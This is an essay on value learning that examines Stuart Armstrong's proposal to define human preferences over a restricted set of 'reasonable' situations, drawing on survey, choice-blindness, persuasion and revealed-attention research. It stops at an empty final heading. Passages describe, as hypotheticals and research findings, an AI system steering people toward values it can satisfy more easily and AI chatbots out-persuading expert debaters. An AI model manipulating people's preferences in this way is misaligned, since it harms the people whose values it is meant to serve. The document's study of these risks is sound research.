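# Defining human preferences over a restricted set of situations

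## What does it mean to restrict the set of situations?

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system infers what people value and takes the result as its goal, so that nobody has to write the goal down. The usual argument for it is that our values seem too complex to program explicitly, as Petersen (2020) puts it in *Machines learning values*. But the approach requires people to have values that the system can infer. Sotala says in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that no satisfactory definition of human values exists. Most people have also never formed a view about most of the ways the world might go.

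Some researchers define a person's preferences over a smaller set than every possible state of the world. They use the judgements she makes in ordinary circumstances, the options she actually weighed, or the outcomes she can make sense of. Stuart Armstrong worked out the fullest proposal of this kind in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2019. He counts a judgement as evidence of a person's preferences only if she makes it, or would make it, in what he calls a "reasonable" situation.

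### Preferences, utility functions and domains

A preference is a comparison someone makes, such as preferring X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it from notions like "good" or "desired", which apply to one thing at a time. The domain of a preference is the set of things it ranks, which might be five desserts on a menu or every possible history of the universe.

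Write W for the set of all possible worlds, where a world is one full way that things could be. A complete ranking of W is a relation ≽, read "at least as good as", with two properties:

- Completeness: for any worlds w and v, either w ≽ v or v ≽ w (if both hold, the person is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if w ≽ v and v ≽ x, then w ≽ x.

A utility function u gives every world a number, with higher numbers for better worlds, so that u(w) ≥ u(v) exactly when w ≽ v. If W is finite and the ranking is complete, such a function always exists, because we can give the worst world 0, the next worst 1, and so on, with ties sharing a number. These numbers represent only the order of the worlds. For the gaps between them to be meaningful, we also need the person's preferences over gambles. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to build a utility function from those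 preferences. A reward function similarly assigns numbers to the steps or states in a task, like the points in a game.

Preferences need not be complete. Armstrong (2018) makes this point explicitly in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, contrasting preferences with utility and reward functions, which put everything in order. In the Encyclopedia's example, a person choosing among five objects knows that she likes A best and never has to decide how B, C, D and E compare with one another. So we need a second relation, P, alongside the complete ranking. P holds between some pairs of worlds and leaves the other pairs unranked.

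A person could directly compare only a tiny fraction of possible worlds. Suppose that twenty yes/no features describe a world completely (war or no war, sushi for dinner or not). That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 worlds and about 550 billion pairs of them. Someone who judged a new pair every second, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would get through about 1.7 billion pairs, or 0.3 per cent. If her preferences were perfectly consistent, she could use transitivity to sort all the worlds with about 20 million comparisons. At one a minute, that would still take more than fifty years of waking life, and each additional feature would more than double the number of comparisons. Real worlds differ in far more than twenty ways, and real people do not judge with perfect consistency.

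The blanks also differ in kind. Some have exactly one right answer, which the person would find if she reflected or learned more. Others have several possible answers, and nothing about her settles which is right. Still others involve pairs of outcomes that she cannot compare at all; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses this last possibility to argue against representing human values as utilities. The mix matters for value learning because an AI system can discover an answer that is already implicit in the person, but where several answers would fit her equally well, somebody has to choose one.

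### What ambitious value learning asks for

The demand for a complete ranking comes from the most ambitious version of the project. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), presents it as a way to define the behaviour that people would want from an AI system, leaving aside how to compute it. The system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises its expected value. Shah allows unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data from placing a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with false memories of her life so far, and watching what she does. But the function has to capture what people care about well enough for a system more capable than they are to act on it and do better than they would have themselves.

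An ambitious value learner needs a definition of human preferences that holds in every situation. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a system that could go on pursuing its user's goals if the user died tomorrow, and could rebuild the right sort of civilisation if humanity disappeared. Such a system needs answers about population ethics (how to weigh lives that may or may not come to exist), which creatures matter, and technologies that nobody has foreseen. A narrow value learner learns smaller goals, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without introducing another.

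Much current practice looks narrow by this standard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, its practitioners mostly aim to improve specific skills, not to calibrate the model to specific values. Christiano thinks the narrow approach can achieve more than it first appears to, since a narrow learner could pick up the goal of "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy". He also grants that perhaps only the ambitious version solves the problem people ultimately care about. Armstrong's proposal falls somewhere between the two, because he wants to build the ambitious product, a utility function for an AI to act on, from a modest amount of evidence.

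In the discussion under Shah's post, Shah argued that the ambitious target exists, at least in principle, because one could rank all possible sequences of actions, pick the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. A commenter replied that "best" is a normative word and that he had no idea how to reduce it to anything one could check. The reply seems right to me for a single person's preferences. At the least, Shah's argument starts from an ordering over all action sequences, and the arithmetic above suggests that nobody already has one.

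### Three things one might restrict

In one of Armstrong's examples, Mrs X walks past a restaurant and thinks that she would like some sushi. A theorist who wants to consider only familiar situations could limit three things about this thought.

One restriction is on the situation that she judges from. Mrs X is on the pavement, sober, a little hungry and under no pressure, so Armstrong accepts her thought as evidence. He would discard it if someone had drugged her or operated on her brain until she craved sushi, because such methods can make a person endorse almost anything. The situation may also be hypothetical. If Mr Y never went near the restaurant but would have wanted sushi if he had, he has the preference too. Armstrong needs this allowance because, as he observes in *One-step hypothetical preferences*, few of a person's preferences are present in her mind at any moment, and a short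 question or a chance sight brings up the rest.

A person's answers can still conflict across ordinary situations. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking a man at various times, in various words, what he would pay for the same small violin. The invented answers average about 5.5, but they vary between morning, midday and evening, and also change when the questioner truthfully mentions that the violin is handmade. Armstrong uses the man's meta-preferences (his preferences about his own preferences or about how to combine them) to decide which price is really his. For example, the man might trust his evening self more, or think it a little silly to be swayed by the word "handmade".

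A theorist could instead limit the outcomes that the preference ranks. Mrs X might rank an evening with sushi against an evening without it. A definition limited to outcomes like these would not cover how she ranks a galaxy with a sushi bar on every planet against a galaxy with none, however clear-headed she was when asked.

The last candidate is the set of options she weighed. Suppose the street has a dozen restaurants, but Mrs X noticed only the sushi bar and the kebab shop next door, and she chose sushi. An observer who assumes she weighed all twelve will conclude that she ranks sushi above everything else on the street, when her choice is evidence only that she prefers sushi to kebab. Researchers on choice call the options a person actually weighed her consideration set (the term is not Armstrong's), and they have built models of limited attention around it.

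Let S be the set of situations that a person might judge from. Each situation s in S yields an incomplete relation P(s). Limiting the situations means picking a subset R of S and discarding P(s) for every s outside R. Limiting the outcomes means picking a subset of W and deleting every comparison that involves a world outside it. Limiting the options restricts which comparisons an observer may infer from a choice. If Mrs X had the menu A, considered only the part C, and picked c, the observer may record c ≽ x for each x in C and nothing about the rest of A.

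Restricting the situations in which people form preferences does not restrict the outcomes they can judge. Someone sitting in her kitchen can hold a view on what people should do if plants were conscious, and Armstrong counts that view because she formed it in a reasonable situation. He says the same of a person who considers, for the first time, whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Ordinary outcomes also don't make a situation reasonable. Armstrong would still reject a drugged Mrs X's ranking, even if she ranked only tonight's dinners. And a sober Mrs X, thinking about familiar food on a familiar street, can still overlook ten restaurants.

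Mrs X compares partly specified outcomes, not whole worlds. Armstrong formalises this in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A person judges between two sets of states in a mental model, where a few properties have values and the rest are free to vary, and a function maps each set of states to a set of worlds. Read literally, "sushi tonight" then covers every world in which Mrs X eats sushi tonight, including those in which the rice was conscious, though she surely had no such world in mind. Which worlds her judgement applies to therefore depends on how one treats the properties she left open, and her ordinary situation does not settle that.

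### Four complaints about human values

Armstrong restricts the set of situations because, as he says in several posts, human values are contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. His 2018 post defines each of these terms.

A person's values are contradictory when she holds firm opinions that conflict. For example, she may enjoy food and want to be thin, or respect human rights and want to reduce harm in a case where she cannot do both. A commenter objected that the first example is just a balance between two smaller utilities, which is the opposite of a mess. That may be fair for food, since most people do strike some balance, but it is less convincing for rights and harm, where a person may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. Restricting the set of situations does little to remove contradictions, since Mrs X can want the sushi and want to save her money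 in a single situation.

Values are underdefined when a person has no strong opinion and her answer depends on how the question is phrased. Armstrong's best example, in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017), is a survey of Americans in 1950. Asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36 per cent agreed; asked next about American journalists in the Soviet Union, 66 per cent did. When the interviewers reversed the order, 90 per cent supported the American journalists and 73 per cent the communist ones. Armstrong supposes that most respondents were weakly attached to both press freedom and their country, and that the first question activated one of these attachments. He thinks it is a mistake to ask what their real view was.

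People can have a preference and still give unstable answers. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) draws on 59 surveys and reports that about a quarter of respondents give a different answer when asked the same question twice. In a talk on the paper, King attributed much of this to randomness intrinsic to people rather than to absent preferences or bad questionnaires. The journalist survey is harder to explain that way, because randomness would affect both question orders alike, and changing the order alone moved support for the communist journalists by 37 percentage points.

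The same commenter gave another explanation for underdefined values, which is that people are bad at predicting consequences and would come to a firm preference if they could live with each alternative for a while. If so, most of the blanks in P have one right answer, and an AI system could help people find it. Armstrong's view implies that many of the blanks could be filled in several ways. The survey results can't be used to tell which view is right, because the respondents didn't get to live under both press laws.

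Values shift over time, often predictably, with social pressure, a new role in life or new information. A politician can sway a large part of the public with a single pronouncement. Some changes are plainly sensible, as when a man who used to put food before his weight falls ill and reconsiders. Armstrong's term "changeable" covers both sensible changes and bad ones. Because values change, a claim about what someone prefers must specify a time, and in his later work Armstrong defines a person's preferences at or around a given moment.

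A person's values can be manipulated if they depend on incidental details, such as which question she hears first, because whoever controls those details has some control over what she comes to want. An AI system tasked with satisfying the public's view on foreign journalists could ask its questions in whichever order produced the view that was easier to satisfy. Armstrong writes that the possibility of an agent manipulating the values it is supposed to maximise led him to look for ways to prevent it.

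## Why not define preferences over every possible state?

A definition that counts a person's judgements in every possible situation also counts judgements that somebody manipulated her into making. This is Armstrong's main reason for excluding some situations, since he thinks the right situation can lead people to endorse or reject almost anything.

If he is right, counting every possible situation gives us almost no rankings. Take two worlds, w and v. If one situation would bring Mrs X to prefer w and another would bring her to prefer v, then pooling her judgements from all the situations in S gives us both preferences and no ranking. Going with the majority of situations doesn't solve this, because S contains every possible situation, and for each conversation that would win Mrs X over to w, we can describe endless variants with different wording or weather. Which side has the majority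 depends on how we count the variants, and to choose a rule for counting them, we must already decide which situations matter. The learner in *What is ambitious value learning?* would face this whole problem, since its data include people's behaviour in any simulated environment with any false memories.

Armstrong's examples of drugs and brain surgery are a weak test of the premise, though. Almost nobody would want an AI system to take its goals from someone undergoing brain surgery, and a theorist could exclude a short list of such cases without adopting anything like Armstrong's proposal. His argument is stronger if milder methods also change what people endorse.

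### How far people can be moved

In the first choice-blindness experiment, which Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, participants looked at 15 pairs of women's faces and said which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked for their reasons, but in three trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent remained undetected after the experiment. Some people explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Johansson's group and others have since found the effect with tastes, smells and sounds. Johansson's group has also reported that false feedback can reverse people's moral attitudes moments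 after they state them and shift how they intend to vote.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. They showed 41 people 30 pairs of colour photographs on a screen and swapped the chosen picture eight times. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps during the experiment. When the experimenters then explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, participants identified most of the rest, which brought the total to 92 per cent. Nine of the ten people who had said nothing during the experiment explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choices they never made.

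Picking out a swapped pair afterwards might show only that people remember what they chose. But participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they did not mention. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces. The first experiment has a weakness as a test of preferences, because it asked people to guess which photograph had the higher rating in a competition. Noticing that the screen shows a guess they didn't make doesn't show that people would hold on to a preference.

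If people in choice blindness experiments really do miss the swap, then a card trick can change their preferences between similar faces. If they notice and play along, they may still prefer the face they first chose and be giving false explanations. In either case, a value learner that relied on those explanations would record a preference for the wrong face, so it should discard what people say when the setting has been manipulated. Neither reading comes close to showing that people would endorse almost anything, since few participants can have cared much which of two strangers' photographs they were handed.

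Political argument is a harder test, because people often already have a view. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human who argued for it. The researchers measured each effect against a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Across the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by 13.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 4.7 for randomly recruited members of the public. After talking to an AI, 48 per cent of the people who had initially opposed the policy supported it.

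A value learner that learned from behaviour instead of stated opinions would face the same problem. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

These are large effects for a short chat, but a shift of 14 points out of 100 doesn't show that people can be persuaded to endorse anything. The debaters had also picked the ten policies on which they expected to be most persuasive, and some of the converts probably began near the midpoint. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect among those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

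That drift gives Armstrong some support, because it suggests that many participants had a more settled view that their rating straight after the conversation did not reflect well. A definition that covers every situation would count both ratings equally. But a theorist cannot discard every conversation that changes someone's mind, because people also learn from conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants probably picked up some facts and some falsehoods, and a change in the rating does not show how much came from each.

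So the evidence supports a weaker premise than Armstrong's, namely that talk can change many people's views somewhat for a while. That is enough for the argument, which requires only that people's preferences conflict enough between situations for the answer to depend on which situations we count. For policies like these, it evidently does.

### Answers that the question creates

Persuasion changes a view someone already holds, but on many subjects people have no view until somebody asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research, including work by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, on how people form preferences in the moment from the wording of the question, the comparisons on offer and other cues from the context. In a well-known example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many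 patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are identical. Answers also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

Choosing and pricing can even produce opposite rankings, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Suppose we offer Mrs X two bets:

- Bet A gives her a 90 per cent chance of £10.
- Bet B gives her a 10 per cent chance of £90.

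Both bets are worth £9 on average. Asked to choose, she takes A because she likes being nearly sure of winning. Asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she thinks about the size of the prizes and says £8 for A and £12 for B. If she means those prices and prefers more money to less, then she prefers B to A, even though she chose A. No utility function can represent both preferences, since it would have to give A both a higher and a lower number than B.

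Some people who give conflicting answers in two tasks, as Mrs X did, may have a true ranking and have made a slip in one of the tasks. They would correct themselves if we pointed out the conflict. But if Mrs X has no such ranking, asking her more questions will create one, and a different series of questions would have created another. A complete ranking of possible worlds would consist almost entirely of answers created this way, because she has never thought about most of the pairs.

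This argument supports Armstrong's proposal less well than the argument from persuasion does. Choosing and pricing are both ordinary activities, so restricting the set to ordinary situations does not remove Mrs X's reversal, just as it did not remove the variation in prices for the violin. The argument does support keeping the questioning brief. Armstrong warns that the more a questioner interacts with someone, the more extreme the preferences the questioner can create, which is why he relies on short questions instead of long interviews. The research also suggests that familiar subjects are safer. Choosing something tends to make people like it more afterwards, and according to Kanwal and Tran this happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. People presumably have firmer views on their own dinner than on the far future.

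Kanwal and Tran themselves draw a different conclusion. Since every way of eliciting preferences also shapes them, they would stop treating preferences as a fixed target and instead regulate how AI systems influence their development. They want changes in people's preferences to stay coherent, grounded in fact and free of manipulation, among other things. Their proposal still requires sorting situations, because it has to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. It sorts them over the course of a life, whereas Armstrong sorts them at or around one moment.

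### When concepts come apart

Even a firm preference can stop making sense in situations very different from familiar ones. Armstrong explains this with the "web of connotations", his term for the other features that normally accompany a concept and give it its everyday meaning. His example is a preference for "natural" products. He suggests that "natural" ordinarily connotes "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting". A shopper who asks for natural jam seldom has to say which of these she wants, because they usually come together.

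Suppose, to simplify, that every jam she has ever seen was either natural, healthy and traditional, or none of the three. Here are three utility functions that would explain her purchases equally well, counting each feature as 1 if the jam has it and 0 if not:

| Utility function | Familiar natural jam | Familiar factory jam | New synthetic jam, very healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × natural | 3 | 0 | 0 |
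| natural + healthy + traditional | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 × healthy | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The functions match on every jam in her experience but differ on the synthetic one, so we couldn't tell which function is hers from any record of her past shopping. Asking her may not help either, if she has never had a reason to separate the three features.

Real connotations are looser than this. Tobacco is natural and traditional but also unhealthy, so a shopper's attitude to tobacco is a clue to what she values in jam. Because connotations can separate from the word, Armstrong would fall back on those that still have meaning, such as "healthy" and "non-polluting", in worlds where "natural" no longer applies. He treats objections to genetic modification similarly. Some objectors distrust a particular technique and would accept the same plant if selective breeding produced it. Others distrust any attempt to optimise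 living things, including breeding. Armstrong thinks that people's meta-preferences may be especially relevant in cases like these.

So when a concept fails in an unfamiliar state, we can sometimes still recover part of the preference from the concept's connotations. How much we can recover depends on whether the connotations still apply better than the concept does, and sometimes they don't. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, gives his own preference for positive conscious experiences as an example. We recognise such experiences in humans and familiar animals by behaviour, faces and nervous systems. Dai says he has no way to determine whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is enjoying itself. If he values the experience itself, a smile or a nervous system can't substitute for it.

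Some preferences about remote outcomes also contain mistakes. People imagine that reaching a great goal would satisfy them for good, when they would actually get used to it (psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill). Armstrong is willing to call such a preference factually wrong. In principle, such a mistake is easier to deal with than a broken concept, since someone who knew how she would feel could correct it.

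### Human judgement on unfamiliar inputs

Dai suspects the trouble extends to human judgement in general. Machine learning systems often fail when their inputs differ from their training data, a problem called distributional shift. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed or searched for to cause errors. Dai sees no reason to think the human capacity to value things is free of similar faults.

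An AI system could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It could offer pleasures as hard to resist as a far stronger version of social media, or make philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Even a system that sincerely searches for what a person would like most is in effect also searching for adversarial examples, since an input that fools her judgement can score as well as one that is good for her. Dai had thought of people as having something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning led him to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define set of situations, and often behave badly outside it.

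One reader asked how anyone's values could be wrong about themselves. If an image classifier labels a school bus an ostrich, we can check the label against the bus, but there seems to be nothing comparable to check a person's values against. Dai answered that our value functions probably make sense only in a small part of the space of possibilities and behave randomly elsewhere, and that it does not seem right to treat the random part as someone's real values and maximise it. This reply avoids the need for an outside standard, but we still have to distinguish random answers from considered ones that merely surprise us. Someone who thinks hard about an unfamiliar case and reaches a strange conclusion may be right about what she wants.

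Another researcher thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. He agreed that people's quick, intuitive value judgements would be horribly wrong outside current environments. But he said people can also notice that a case is odd and reason about it explicitly, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in. Dai replied that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, as when people argue themselves into what they already want to believe. He suggested that other humans may already have exploited this weakness, in cults and conspiracy theories.

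In their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), which is a reason not to rely on people to notice when something is wrong. However, the AI systems lost their entire advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human-length messages at human speed. Participants may have reasoned better with more time, but the slower AI also made only about a third as many checkable claims, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

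Dai raised a related objection to Shah's simulated environments. Someone with different life experiences would become a different person with different values, so the data would describe many people, and the learner could not combine it into one complete and consistent utility function. Shah suggested starting from the current person, with her real memories, and varying only what happens from now on. This settles whose values the system is studying but not how she would develop, since she might adopt one set of life goals after hearing argument A and another after hearing argument B. Shah accepted that if different experiences do produce different values, that is a good reason to think the search for the true human utility function is doomed.

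Dai was less pessimistic. He proposed that an AI could first learn how a person currently wants her life to go while she works out her values. She might ask for a safe environment, with time to think and other people to talk to. The AI would then learn her utility function only from lives of that sort. This also restricts the set of situations, but the person chooses the restriction. Shah pointed out that the proposal assumes people are not mistaken about how they want their lives to go. They might ask for freedom from manipulation when they would have done better to let the AI argue with them. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about some of this himself. He wanted protection from an AI's arguments because he did not know how to let an AI argue with him safely.

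### The cost of leaving blanks

Broken concepts and unreliable judgement are reasons to distrust what people say about unfamiliar outcomes, but a powerful AI system would bring about many such outcomes. If P does not rank w and v, a system choosing between them must still either act or wait, and P may not rank the consequences of waiting either. A definition that covers only familiar outcomes could therefore work well for booking restaurants but fail when the system starts to redesign cities.

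We also can't count on the world to stay familiar. Dai notes that new addictions and other new technologies would arrive even without AI, and he expects AI to bring them faster than people learn to handle them. What counts as familiar changes too. In 1900 nobody had a settled opinion on in vitro fertilisation, so a definition based on the outcomes familiar that year would not have covered it. People formed their opinions once the technique existed. Armstrong himself expects that as AI systems grow more powerful, people will face unfamiliar situations and become less able to fill the gaps with their own judgement. He adds that this change may happen without our noticing.

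Armstrong's proposal avoids the bluntest form of the objection, because it still counts what Mrs X says in her kitchen about conscious plants. Answering there protects her from drugs, surgery and relentless persuasion. But her concept of a plant still comes from plants that feel nothing, and being in her kitchen doesn't help her judge a case unlike any she has met. Armstrong counts her answer as evidence, but gives it less weight than her opinion on sushi.

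## What do choices reveal when people weighed only some of the options?

A person who answers a question at least knows which outcomes she is comparing, but an AI system that learns from her behavior has to work out which options she was choosing between. Mrs X, for example, noticed only two of the dozen restaurants on her street, so the system would have to work out that she was choosing between those two.

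In the standard theory, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, economists infer that a person who picks x when y is available prefers x to y. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that this inference assumes the person considered y. Someone using a search engine may pick the best link on the first page of results without seeing one on the second page that she would have liked more.

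If we drop the assumption, we can't learn anything about people's preferences from their choices. Whichever restaurant Mrs X picks, we could claim that she noticed only that one, and this claim fits every possible ranking of the twelve. We therefore need some other assumption about what she notices.

### What a changed choice shows

Write C(A) for the options that a person considers when she faces the menu A. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that she picks her favourite option in C(A), and that her ranking is complete, transitive and the same for every menu. They add one assumption about attention, which is that removing an option she hadn't noticed makes no difference to what she notices:

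C(A without y) = C(A) whenever y is not in C(A).

They call a pattern of attention with this property an attention filter. People who are unaware of an option have such a filter, since they can't react to its disappearance. So do people who look only at the three cheapest suppliers, or only at the first page of search results. The assumption can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing jars that a shopper never noticed may lead the shopper to notice another.

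Suppose she picks x from a menu that includes y, and picks something else once y is gone. If she had not noticed y, removing it would have left her considering the same options, and she would have picked x again. So she must have noticed y, and since she still picked x, she prefers x to y. We can also chain such preferences by transitivity. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that nothing else about her preferences follows from her choices, because for any other pair of options, her choices can be explained with either ranking.

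For example, imagine a street with only a sushi bar, a kebab shop and a pizzeria, some of which close on certain days. Mrs X makes these choices:

- With all three open, she picks sushi.
- With only sushi and kebab, she picks sushi.
- With only kebab and pizza, she picks kebab.
- With only sushi and pizza, she picks pizza.

She switches from sushi to pizza when the kebab shop closes, so she prefers sushi to kebab. But her four choices don't show where she ranks pizza. She may like it best and overlook the pizzeria whenever the kebab shop is open, or she may like it least and overlook the sushi bar when the pizzeria is the only other place open.

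This method can overturn what looks like clear evidence. In a version of the supermarket example, a customer likes tea best, then cornflakes, then jam, then muesli. She only visits the first aisle, which holds two products. The cornflakes and muesli boxes are too big to share an aisle, and the shop always puts muesli and jam in the first aisle when it has them. It puts tea there only if space remains after it has placed everything else. She never picks cornflakes when the shop has muesli, and she picks muesli when those are the only two products. The economists Bernheim and Rangel had proposed judging people's welfare directly from patterns like this, without a theory of how they choose. Their criterion ranks muesli as better for her than cornflakes, even though she likes cornflakes more.

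We can infer the shopper's preferences correctly by watching what she takes as products sell out. When everything is in stock, she takes jam. When the muesli sells out, the cornflakes move to the first aisle and she takes those instead, so she prefers jam to muesli. When the jam sells out too, the tea moves up and she takes tea, so she prefers cornflakes to jam. She therefore prefers cornflakes to muesli.

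However, the method yields information only when someone's choices are inconsistent. If her choices fit a single ranking perfectly, removing an option she didn't pick never changes what she picks. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that we then can't tell whether she weighed everything or noticed only what she took. The observer also has to see the same person choose both with and without a given option available.

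### Noticing by chance

People often pick different things from the same menu on different days. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, trace this variation to chance in what people notice. In their model, a person notices each option a with a fixed probability g(a), independently of the others. She picks the best option she noticed, or nothing if she noticed nothing. So she picks a exactly when she notices a and misses everything better:

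probability of picking a = g(a) × the product of (1 − g(b)) over every available b that she prefers to a.

Suppose she prefers salad to a burger, but notices the salad only 30 per cent of the time and the burger 90 per cent of the time. Then she picks:

- the salad with probability 0.3
- the burger with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63
- nothing with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

She chooses the burger about twice as often as the salad, so a learner that ignores attention will infer that she prefers the burger. If the learner uses a common model in which people choose options in proportion to their value, it will estimate the burger's value at 2.1 times the salad's.

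Here too, removing options corrects the mistake. If the canteen stops serving burgers, she still picks the salad 30 per cent of the time. If it stops serving salad instead, she picks the burger 90 per cent of the time, up from 63. Only an option she prefers can reduce another option's chances of being picked, so she must prefer the salad. Manzini and Mariotti show that, with enough variation in the menu, the frequencies uniquely determine both her ranking and her attention to each option.

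An observer can even work out her attention, meaning the probability that she notices each option, from how often she picks nothing, without knowing her ranking. For example, some menus might include a soup that she notices half the time. She picks nothing with probability 0.07 when the menu is salad and burger, 0.35 when it is salad and soup, and 0.05 when it is burger and soup. Her attention to the salad is then 1 − √(0.07 × 0.35 / 0.05) = 0.3. Choice frequencies could also show whether Mrs X prefers pizza or sushi. Closing the pizzeria makes her more likely to pick sushi if she prefers pizza, but leaves that probability unchanged if she prefers sushi.

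All this depends on her paying the same attention to an option on every menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in the working-paper version of *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, prove that if attention may vary freely with the menu, every strict ranking fits every set of frequencies in which each option has some chance of being picked or passed over. In the canteen, someone who prefers the burger, and notices it 63 per cent of the time and the salad 81 per cent of the time, produces the same 30, 63 and 7 per cent. If her attention were fixed, we could expose the difference by removing the burger, since she would then pick the salad 81 per cent of the time. But if her attention can change with the menu, we can always suppose that she notices the salad only 30 per cent of the time when it is alone.

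What choices reveal also depends on whether a person can pick nothing. The working paper also considers a person who keeps looking until she notices at least one option. If she only ever chooses between two options, her choices fit either ranking of the two.

Researchers who study real purchases can seldom remove products one at a time. According to *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026), they instead ask people what they considered, treat the consideration set as a hidden variable, or try to approximate the rules of thumb people use to screen products. Some assume only that people consider at least a certain number of options, but this generally narrows down people's preferences without determining them exactly. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) examines whether economists can work out how a change affects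 people's welfare without separating preferences from attention. That would be less useful to a value learner, which needs to know what people would want from options nobody has offered them yet.

### When a robot assumes the wrong options

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study the same mistake in robots that learn a reward function from people. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. The robot assumes she also saw the cheaper pack, which has more peanuts, so it concludes that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

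Their robot treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick better options but sometimes slip. It takes the probability of a choice c to be

exp(β × r(c)) / the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ it thinks the person had,

where r is her reward function and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that she cares about value (1 for the cheap pack, 0 for the flashy one) or about flashiness (the reverse), and that β is 2. If she had weighed both packs, she would buy the flashy one 12 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. So a single purchase makes the robot 88 per cent confident that she likes flashiness. If it had known that she noticed only one pack, it would have learned nothing, because she would have bought that pack either way.

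Freedman and colleagues ran simulations to find out which errors do the most harm. A simulated person showed a robot the best path, among her own set of options, across a 20-by-20 grid with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The robot assumed she had chosen from a different set, inferred from her path how she valued lava and each extra step, and then planned its own path. Its regret is how much worse it did, by her true reward function, than it would have done if it had known her options. Negative regret means the error helped. The researchers generated 24 cases of each error across four grids.

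| Options the robot assumed | Did the person consider the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some of hers and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the typical mistake did not make the robot do any worse. Assuming too few options gave a regret of 0.04, and assuming too many gave −0.04. These values are equal and opposite because swapping the person's set of options with the robot's turns one error into the other and reverses the regret, as long as the person would pick the same path from both sets.

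The mean in the last row is high because of a few terrible cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. According to the researchers, such cases can arise when a person considers only two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other path the robot considers is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that she likes both lava and long journeys, when in fact she dislikes both.

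Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes this last kind of error less likely. This advice doesn't suit the peanuts example, where assuming the larger set misled the robot. A larger set protects the robot from learning the exact opposite of a person's preferences only if she weighed at least two options, because then the set must contain something worse than her pick. The shopper noticed only one pack, so the robot has no such protection in her case.

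Assuming a large set can also do harm when the person weighed several options but missed the best one. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" sounds like "end". The best path avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so she overlooked it and demonstrated a long path with some lava in it. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected the better path, and its regret was 0.666. In the main experiment, the researchers drew the sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The errors might rank differently if the sets reflected what real people overlook.

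### Attention when people compare AI answers

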